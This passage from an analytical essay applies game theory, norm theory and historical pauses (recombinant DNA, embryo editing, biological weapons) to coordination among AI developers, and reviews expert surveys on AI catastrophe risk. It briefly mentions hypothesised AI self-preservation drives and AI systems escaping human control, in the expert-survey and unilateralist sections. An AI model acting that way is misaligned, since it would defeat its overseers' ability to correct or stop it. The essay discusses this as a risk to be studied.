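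They also describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which players could buy an exact private signal of the threshold. Groups did better when players could buy the signal, and better still when everyone could see who had bought it. This suggests that AI developers might coordinate better if they shared their research on dangerous capabilities, or at least let rivals know they had done it. But false information reduced success in the model, especially when it came from people with many connections. A developer that wanted its rivals to slow down would have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

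### A laboratory race between two companies

None of these games offers a prize for getting ahead, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) included one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The company in front won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

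The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% version had a 30% chance of losing everything.

If players could only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the expected payoffs would be as follows.

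| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Required confidence p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | none is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 0.03 |

At 60% and 90% risk this is a coordination game, and at 90% a player should choose Safe even if the opponent will almost certainly choose Unsafe. Yet people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, compared with 64% at 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference.

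Part of the explanation may be that players could mix safe and unsafe moves. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half, and in a nine-round game it carries only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous version. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three versions once players can respond to each other or make an occasional unsafe move. Polborn's model is similar in that a tiny advantage can decide the contest. Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the only equilibrium at 90% risk was to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

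Players seemed to copy each other. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. That figure may partly reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

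The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the one further behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this was statistically significant only in some analyses, and the pattern was different after a player's own unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that all their findings about copying and race position came from exploratory analyses, which they chose after their original predictions had failed, and that these analyses don't establish cause and effect.

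A more basic limitation is that the players didn't share the danger. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the setback didn't hurt the opponent. In the 90% version, it could be wise to finish just behind a reckless rival and let the rival take the risk, which nobody could do in a global catastrophe. The experiment is good evidence that a contest can keep people taking risks that are bad for them, but it doesn't show how they would behave if a rival's risks could ruin them too.

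### Agreed limits as a substitute for the threshold

Developers might reply that they don't need to know where the real threshold is. They could agree on a limit that is probably well short of it, such as a maximum level of capability, and treat that as the point where the danger begins. They would then have to coordinate only on a yes-or-no choice, as with von Wendt's "red lines".

Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when a threshold is real and known, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". An agreed limit lacks this enforcement because crossing it doesn't itself cause a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this is why climate negotiators wanted scientists to choose the limit on global warming, since a limit chosen by politicians wouldn't have been credible.

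In the numerical game, the rival's response would have to replace nature as the deterrent. At C = 45, a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 5.5 instead of 6, so it has no reason to race outright. But suppose it can go slightly over the agreed limit, which gains it 1 and adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. It is then better off by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If the rival notices and the next round becomes a joint race, the developer gets −4 in that round instead of 6, a loss of 10. Going over the limit therefore lowers the developer's expected payoff if there is more than about a 5.5% chance that the rival will notice and respond.

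So an agreed limit could work without an outside authority if developers can detect small breaches, are willing to respond to them, and expect to keep dealing with each other long enough for the response to matter. The last section's evidence that people cooperate more with partners they will meet again also supports this.

Direct tests of agreed targets are less encouraging. In the 2012 chip experiment, groups that didn't know the threshold proposed targets averaging 166 chips and then bought 77. But they played only once, so nobody could respond to a broken promise. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, groups adopted the average of their proposals as an official target and could see one another's payments. Those facing a wide range of possible thresholds still pledged less than the target required and paid less than they had pledged.

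Reviewing people's pledges doesn't seem to solve this. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), a review process affected targets and pledges more than contributions, and any increase in contributions was fairly small. The best support for interim limits comes from another experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe. Groups that had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one, but these groups knew the final threshold.

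None of these experiments involved limits on AI capabilities or a rival that could respond to a breach by racing. They show that naming a target isn't enough to coordinate a group, but they didn't test whether the threat of a renewed race would be enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing countries' incentives rather than relying on fear of the disaster, and they give two examples. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, so a country that expects the others to join wants to join too. For AI, trade restrictions imposed under a treaty would be enforcement. The other example is MARPOL, a treaty that reduced oil pollution from tankers by setting technical standards that became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted them. A safety standard with that property might spread among AI developers without anyone punishing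 those who refused it, but it would need to offer developers some benefit besides a lower risk of catastrophe.

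## Social norms without a sanctioning authority

People follow many rules that no authority enforces, even when they would gain by breaking them. For example, diners tip waiters they will never see again. If restraint became such a rule among AI developers, it might hold even where one of them could gain by racing.

### Norms, conventions and moral rules

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an exact definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a *social norm* in a group if enough members know that it applies to their situation and would prefer to follow it on two conditions:

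1. **Empirical expectations.** They believe that enough of the others follow the rule.
2. **Normative expectations.** They believe that enough of the others think they ought to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others might reward or punish them.

A *convention*, such as driving on the right, needs only the first condition, because following it is in each person's own interest once the others do. A *moral rule* needs neither condition, so a person who refuses to kill people she dislikes doesn't first check that others refuse too. Bicchieri says that such rules demand an unconditional commitment, at least in principle, though she admits that people surrounded by violence may eventually abandon it.

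Social norms apply to situations in which a player gains by defecting, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A player who follows a norm of cooperation would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but still defects against a defector. When both players follow the norm, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

In the numerical game, for instance, when C is 30 a developer gets 7 from racing against a restrained rival and 6 from restraint, so it races. Suppose that breaking a norm that the rival keeps lowers the developer's payoff by 3, through bad conscience or lost goodwill. Racing alone is then worth 4, and a developer does better with restraint if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will hold back. At C = 42, lowering the payoff by 1 would reduce the required confidence from 80% to 40%.

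What restraint would be therefore depends on the payoffs:

| C | Best choice without a norm | What restraint would be |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Racing, whatever the rival does | A social norm or a moral rule |
| 40 to 50 | The same as the rival | A convention, which could grow into a social norm |
| Above 50 | Restraint, whatever the rival does | Neither, since each developer has its own reason |

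Bicchieri's example of the last kind is wearing a coat in winter in Pittsburgh. Everyone does it and everyone expects it, but people don't wear coats because of those expectations. In the version of the game where a second racer adds no risk, restraint never becomes this kind of behavior and remains a convention however large C is.

Bicchieri argues that a convention tends to become a social norm when breaking it harms other people. In a stag hunt, one hunter who chases a hare can spoil the hunt for all the others, so they may start to punish anyone who does. A developer that races also endangers its rivals, so they have a reason to object even if self-interest alone would have kept them from racing.

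A developer would hold back after its rivals had started racing only if it followed a moral rule. But its restraint wouldn't stop the others, and at C = 30 a rival certain of that restraint would do better by racing. People who follow a social norm, by contrast, stop when they see others break it. Bicchieri notes that in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate a lot at first and then much less once a few have defected.

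By her definition, a norm can also exist while nobody follows it, if people are willing to follow it but don't expect enough others to do the same. They may be wrong about the others. She cites a survey in Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would be. So the race among developers doesn't prove that they would reject a norm of restraint, since each may be waiting for the others.

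### When people say one thing and do another

AI developers who warn about the race while taking part in it send two conflicting messages. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) tests which kind of message people follow, and *Normative expectations and subjective beliefs* (Wang, 2022) describes the experiment in detail.

Bicchieri and Xiao had each "dictator" divide $10 between herself and a stranger. Before the division, they told dictators what 60% of the people in an earlier session had done, what 60% had said dictators should do, or both. They counted a gift of $4 or $5 as fair and one of $1 or $2 as selfish.

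| What dictators heard about the earlier session | Made a fair offer |
|---|---|
| Most were fair | 52% |
| Most said one should be fair | 48% |
| Most were selfish | 33% |
| Most said one should be selfish | 21% |
| Most were fair, but most said one should be selfish | 45% |

In the last row, hearing that most people had been fair largely cancelled the effect of hearing that most held selfish opinions. A sixth group heard the reverse, that most people believed in fairness but had been selfish, which is closer to the position of AI developers. This group behaved more like dictators who had heard only about selfish conduct than like those who had heard only about fair opinions, though it did not differ significantly from either. In Bicchieri and Xiao's analysis of the dictators' own beliefs, those who expected others to be fair were more likely to be fair themselves. Once the analysis controlled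 for that expectation, what dictators thought others approved of made no significant difference.

Statements about what most people approved of did change expectations when nothing contradicted them. Players in the dictator game who heard only that most people believed in fairness expected 60% of the others to be fair, while those who heard only that most people approved of selfishness expected 18%. Public declarations by AI developers could therefore raise expectations of restraint, but the effect probably wouldn't last if everyone could see the same developers racing.

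The evidence that people follow what others do more than what they are told they should do is fairly weak. *Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) calls an earlier study's results "somewhat inconclusive" because the two groups that heard conflicting messages were about equally fair. Its own online experiment, in which 1,200 dictators each had $1 to share, found the opposite pattern. Telling people that most dictators gave a certain amount made no clear difference, but telling them that "it is suggested" they give that amount made them more likely to do so. Some may have taken the suggestion as an instruction from the experimenters, and no AI developer would get such an instruction from a rival.

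A dictator in the dictator game also loses nothing if other dictators are selfish. A developer may do worse by holding back alone than by racing, so it has a stronger reason to watch its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives corruption as an example of a practice that persists although it harms nearly everyone. It may continue even when the harm brings a society to the brink of collapse.

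### Who can punish without being in charge

According to Bicchieri, people follow norms out of fear of punishment, out of a desire to please, or because they accept that others are right to expect it of them. The first two motives fail when nobody can see what a person does. A norm about hidden conduct therefore needs a critical number of people who would follow it even when unobserved.

When others can see a breach, they can penalize it in several ways without any legal power. The mildest is disapproval, which matters most to people who care what their peers think. Staff can refuse to do the work or leave, which could hurt an AI developer badly if few people had the skills to replace them. Investors and charities can take their money elsewhere. Journals can reject papers, and professional bodies can exclude members.

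There is no sharp line between these pressures and enforcement by a third party. An engineer who resigns withdraws only her own labour. A journal that rejects a paper on ethical grounds does something similar, but if every journal adopts the same rule, they act much like an authority. A public funder that makes safety rules a condition of its grants is a government body punishing those who break them. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the approval he needed. His university made him step down as head of department, and the US National Institutes of Health withdrew some of his funding. The university's penalty is close to the borderline, and the loss of funding is clearly enforcement.

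Journals and public funders have much less power over an AI company that keeps its research secret and raises money from private investors. Its own staff probably have more, as long as they agree about the danger.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In June 1971, Robert Pollack was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York when he heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Pollack feared the result might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). He drafted a letter of warning with a colleague but never sent it. Berg gave up the experiment.

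Berg's private restraint evidently did not create a norm. By 1974, other scientists were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry foreign genes into bacteria, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of them planned the same kind of experiment that Berg had abandoned. "I was really shocked," Berg told the magazine.

That July, Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, the pioneers of the new technique, also signed, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. By signing, they publicly promised to stop work from which they had the most to gain.

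Before the letter appeared, many scientists in the field knew that others were likely to agree with it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a workshop in Ghent in May 1974 at which one of the signatories, Daniel Nathans, outlined the recommendations and the audience generally agreed. Another signatory presented them at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards. Two European scientists who hoped to use the technique then wrote to the head of the European Molecular Biology Organization to ask for safety recommendations and special laboratories for risky work. Ten more researchers signed their letter.

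The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested the pause but all of them observed it. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They partly lifted it and replaced it with precautions based on each experiment's risk.

Nobody inspected laboratories during those months, so the claim that everyone complied rests only on the absence of a known breach. A scientist who broke the pause to be first would have had to publish the result, revealing the breach, but this did not deter people who didn't intend to publish. The Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme, partly using the new genetic methods, and outsiders could not have known whether its scientists were doing any of the postponed experiments.

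### Editing human embryos

Scientists deliberately repeated this approach when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter human embryos. *Trust in Science* (2017) compares the two debates. In both, scientists first talked informally, then published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

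Any fertility clinic with a capable laboratory could break the norm against creating gene-edited babies, and because the babies would look like any others, a breach would become known only if somebody disclosed it. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had already recorded videos to publicise the births when a journalist found his entry in a clinical trials register shortly before the announcement. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had objected in private, but none had warned the public.

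He Jiankui knew about the danger and the norm, but the norm had become less clear. In 2017, the US National Academies had said that trials of heritable genome editing might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions, and he took this as encouragement. He seems to have expected at least some praise. Instead, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

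A third edited child was born in 2019, from a pregnancy that had begun before the scandal. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that year that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he didn't go ahead after the health ministry called the idea premature. So one breach didn't lead to a rush of others, though the laboratory results suggest it might have. But the prison sentence came after the breach, and such punishment can protect a norm only if the world survives the first violation. It might not survive an uncontrollable AI.

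### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Although it is legally binding, in practice it has had to work much like a norm, because no body verifies that countries comply. A country can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Everyone involved in the Biological Weapons Convention understood what the weapons could do. The United States had already renounced its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, nevertheless expanded its programme after signing and hid much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like a vaccine factory from the outside.

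In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government was suspicious but couldn't prove anything, and some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

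Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really stopped developing biological weapons. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they may have been in a coordination game and developed the weapons because they expected the Americans to do so. They may equally have wanted an advantage over a rival they knew had none, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A norm fails in both cases, but better evidence of American restraint could have helped only in the first.

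Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct can last a long time because nobody sees the breaches, then collapse quickly once people learn how common breaches are. The ban on biological weapons didn't collapse after 1992. More countries joined, and no country openly claimed a right to have the weapons. The shame attached to these weapons evidently affects what governments admit to, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from working on them.

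### Why one norm held and two were broken

| | Recombinant DNA pause | Embryo editing | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from a breach** | Publishing some months early | Fame as the first | Military advantage |
| **Who could break it** | A small but growing number of laboratories | Many clinics and laboratories | Any industrial state |
| **How a breach would show** | In the published results | If somebody talked | Through accidents, spies or defectors |
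| **What happened** | No known breach in seven months | A breach within three years | Large-scale breach from the start |

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. But having few players is clearly not enough to sustain a norm, since one of the two superpowers broke the convention. Widespread agreement that something is wrong is not enough either, since all three norms had it to some degree.

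The size of the prize fits better. A molecular biologist who waited until Asilomar lost a few months, and so did her competitors. If a developer that races alone in the numerical game gets 20 instead of 10, before subtracting its share of the catastrophe, racing is worth 17 to it at C = 30. It would have to lose more than 11 by breaking the norm for restraint to be the better choice, compared with just over 1 in the original game. Informal disapproval might plausibly impose the smaller loss.

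The important part of visibility seems to be whether someone who breaks the norm must reveal it to benefit. Molecular biologists wanted credit from the same colleagues who had asked them to wait. He Jiankui also wanted credit, but misjudged whether he would get it. The Soviet army didn't need credit from anyone. An AI company has to reveal a new system publicly to sell it, but not to use it privately to speed up its own research.

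The successful norm was also the clearest and covered the shortest period. The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, and a conference would soon review them. The norm against embryo editing left scientists to judge whether the procedure had become safe enough and whether society agreed. A pause on AI development would probably be easier to keep if it covered specified work and had a review date.

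The main objection to using the 1974 pause as a model is that the scientists didn't rely on a norm for long. The National Institutes of Health adopted the Asilomar guidelines soon afterwards, as Clason notes in a profile of Berg, and laboratories that wanted its funding had to follow them. In October 1974, during the pause, the agency had already set up the advisory committee that Berg's letter requested, and many American molecular biologists depended on its grants. They may have held back partly because they expected rules or hoped to head off stricter ones from Congress.

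This is only a partial explanation, because there were no such rules in July 1974 and scientists in other countries stopped too. *BERG, PAUL*, a short biography, reports the view that agreement was possible largely because of Berg's integrity and authority. But the norm had to last only until the guidelines were ready, and commercial pressure was still weak. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year the guidelines came out. We can't know from this episode whether scientists would have kept to an unenforced pause for several more years while companies competed to make insulin from bacteria. AI developers would be trying to start a pause with that kind of competition already under way.

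## Disagreement about how dangerous AI is

When Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a pause in 1974, they could name two types of experiment that most of their field agreed to postpone. AI developers may not agree that the danger is serious enough to justify a pause. If they don't, making all the information public won't necessarily help them coordinate.

Suppose that in the numerical game developer A believes C is 45, developer B believes it is 35, and both estimates are common knowledge. B expects 6.5 from racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it races whatever A does. A would show restraint if B did, but it knows B will race. Against a racing rival, A expects −4.5 from restraint and −4 from racing, so it races too. Both would have preferred joint restraint to both racing. Each already knows what the other believes, so restating their beliefs won't help.

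Disagreement prevents joint restraint only when the developers' estimates of C fall on either side of 40. If A believed C was 48 and B believed it was 42, joint restraint would still be an equilibrium. But a mistaken suspicion of disagreement can also cause a race. Two developers that both believe C is 42 will race if each thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other believes it is 35.

Developers might also agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree on how likely it is. If both put C at 45, but B thinks each racer adds a risk of 7.8% instead of 10%, B behaves as if C were 35. Roussel and colleagues model two states and treat the cost of losing control as an objective fact. They leave differing beliefs about that cost to future work, but expect them to affect whether a moratorium is rational.

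### The agreement theorem

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) shows that such open disagreement is impossible between two people who reason perfectly and have the same *prior*, which is the probability they give an event before either gets any private information. If each then learns something and revises that estimate, and the revised estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if the two people learned different things.

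The proof uses the set of situations in which, by Aumann's definition, a commonly known fact must be true. This set divides into groups, each made up of situations that the first person can't tell apart. If it is common knowledge that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, then she would put it at 20% in every group, so the chance across the whole set is 20%. The set can also be divided this way for the second person, so if his estimate were commonly known to be 5%, the chance across the whole set would have to be 5%. A shared prior gives the set only one chance of catastrophe, so the two estimates can't both be common knowledge.

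Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one-third. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on one-half. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep reporting their revised estimates.

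Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to guarantee agreement. In an example adapted from Aumann, there are four equally likely situations, and AI is dangerous in the first and the fourth. A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two, and B can tell only whether it is the fourth. In the first situation, A puts the chance of danger at one-half, B puts it at one-third, and each knows the other's figure. But B doesn't know that A knows B's figure, because B can't rule out the third situation, where A wouldn't know it. If A announces that it does, B can rule out the third situation and raises its own estimate to one-half.

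### Why AI experts can still disagree

Aumann acknowledged that people who respect one another's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities. They may have different priors or suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard unpleasant information. Exchanging estimates makes them common knowledge only if people trust each other to report honestly.

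Experts probably disagree about the dangers of AI in large part because they start from different assumptions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

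Some of this disagreement could come from differences in information. Only 21% of the experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI probably read more about its dangers, so this doesn't show that learning the concepts changes minds. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, which could have skewed the results.

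Distrust would be a problem even if everyone started with the same beliefs about the danger, since a developer that intends to race can gain by pretending to be worried. Developers also have a motive to believe that their work is safe, since they might have to give up a great deal of money and prestige if they believed it was dangerous. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive's confidence comes from evidence or wishful thinking, and the executive may not know either.

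### How far apart the experts are

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. But researchers can agree on that while holding very different views of how likely a catastrophe is.

In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular forecasting survey, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

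| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people who accepted every figure in this table could still differ fivefold about the risk this century if one expected slow progress and the other rapid progress. The medians also don't show how much individuals differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers the panel's earlier forecasts on many AI topics, attributes roughly half of the total variation to disagreement among its 339 experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

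Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report numbers that look much more alarming. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a 12% chance with cost-effective precautions.

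However, a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the 21.5% doesn't contradict the panel's figure of 1% or less for 2030. Two developers quoting these numbers to each other might think they disagreed much more than they did. But the experts did disagree about which risks were most worrying. Although the Delphi method is meant to build consensus, no risk was among the top three worries of more than 27% of them.

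Researchers were more relaxed in a slightly older survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). When asked an open question about what worried them most, researchers did not give existential threat as their main answer, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

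Someone can be optimistic about AI overall and still see a serious chance of disaster. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 48% of those who were optimistic overall still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the survey's questions. The survey's results are now mainly of historical interest.

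### The public and the people who decide

A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026 found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% of them wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

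Poll results depend partly on how the questions are worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In one poll, which was probably typical, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A separate poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

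Voters and customers can put pressure on a developer, but it learns little from their opinions about what its rivals believe. Statements by people inside the companies are more useful for that. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20% and Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman has said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10% to 20%, but says that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

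Some of their employees are similarly worried. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says there is a real risk that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". However, the signatories didn't have to agree on how large the risk was, and employees who disagreed with the statement could decline to sign.

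Musk's and Amodei's estimates overlap, which is encouraging, but they don't show whether either would hold back. In the numerical game, whether a developer holds back depends on how much risk it thinks it would add by racing. A developer that put the overall risk at 20% might even race because of that risk, if Tan's "saviour premium" applied.

Governments may also disagree with the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and that his administration has said the United States can't pause because China won't. Better evidence of the danger might change Trump's mind about the risk, but it wouldn't by itself show him that China would pause.

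### When the most optimistic developer decides

An optimist can do harm even with unselfish motives. In 1859, a landowner in Australia, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits, as many other people could have done. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of a situation in which several people can each take a risky step alone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, the person who most overestimates the benefits will act.

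When several developers can each release a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

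A pause that everyone must observe has the same weakness, because one developer can spoil it. Suppose C is really 45 and five developers each estimate it with a typical error of 5. Each has about a 16% chance of estimating C below 40, and there is about a 58% chance that at least one of them does. A developer that trusts such a low estimate will race even if it is sure that the others will hold back.

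The errors may not be independent. If all five developers rely on the same flawed test, the chance that at least one goes ahead could be as low as 10%. But if one did, they all would, and comparing their conclusions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, by which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They suggest three ways to do it:

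- **Share information.** Everyone pools their data and reasoning before deciding. This may be impractical, or dangerous if the information itself could do harm, and people may still disagree afterwards.
- **Allow for the curse.** A developer asks how safe the system is likely to be if everyone else has judged it too dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, an agent acting alone should proceed if its estimate of the benefit is above 0. With four agents, each should require an estimate of at least 1, which is as large as the typical error.
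- **Defer in action but not in belief.** People can follow existing laws or customs, or hold a vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, each can imagine how one would go. Someone who still thinks the group is wrong can keep saying so.

The table shows how much a majority vote would help if each developer had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe.

| Developers | At least one wrongly goes ahead | A majority wrongly votes to go ahead |
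|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

Deference would also solve the problem in the opening example. If B agreed to a pause that it thought unnecessary, it would give up 0.5 by its own estimate, and A would then have reason to pause too. B could decide that A's restraint was worth this small loss, since it would expect only −2 from a joint race. But B would still be tempted to race once A had stopped.

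*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse depends on people failing to reason about their own position. An agent who realises that she would be acting only because she is the most optimistic should become more cautious on her own. The essay accepts the formal result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss much of this themselves, but they doubt that real people could do the calculation, which usually requires knowing roughly how many others could act.

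Another objection is that acting without permission has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this about the past. Many dissidents and inventors would have failed if they had deferred to their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action too much for other reasons.

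This objection is strong for science in general but weaker for AI systems that could escape human control. The benefits from many successful mavericks can outweigh the harm from a plague of rabbits, but not human extinction. The historical record also can't include a mistake that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record it.

It is also unclear who should vote. If only the developers able to build a dangerous system have a say, anyone who gave up that work because it seemed too risky loses her vote, which tilts the result towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision would affect. They also consider excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result, though with AI that could exclude the developer whose agreement matters most. Their principle is meant for people motivated by the common good, whereas developers also want to win.

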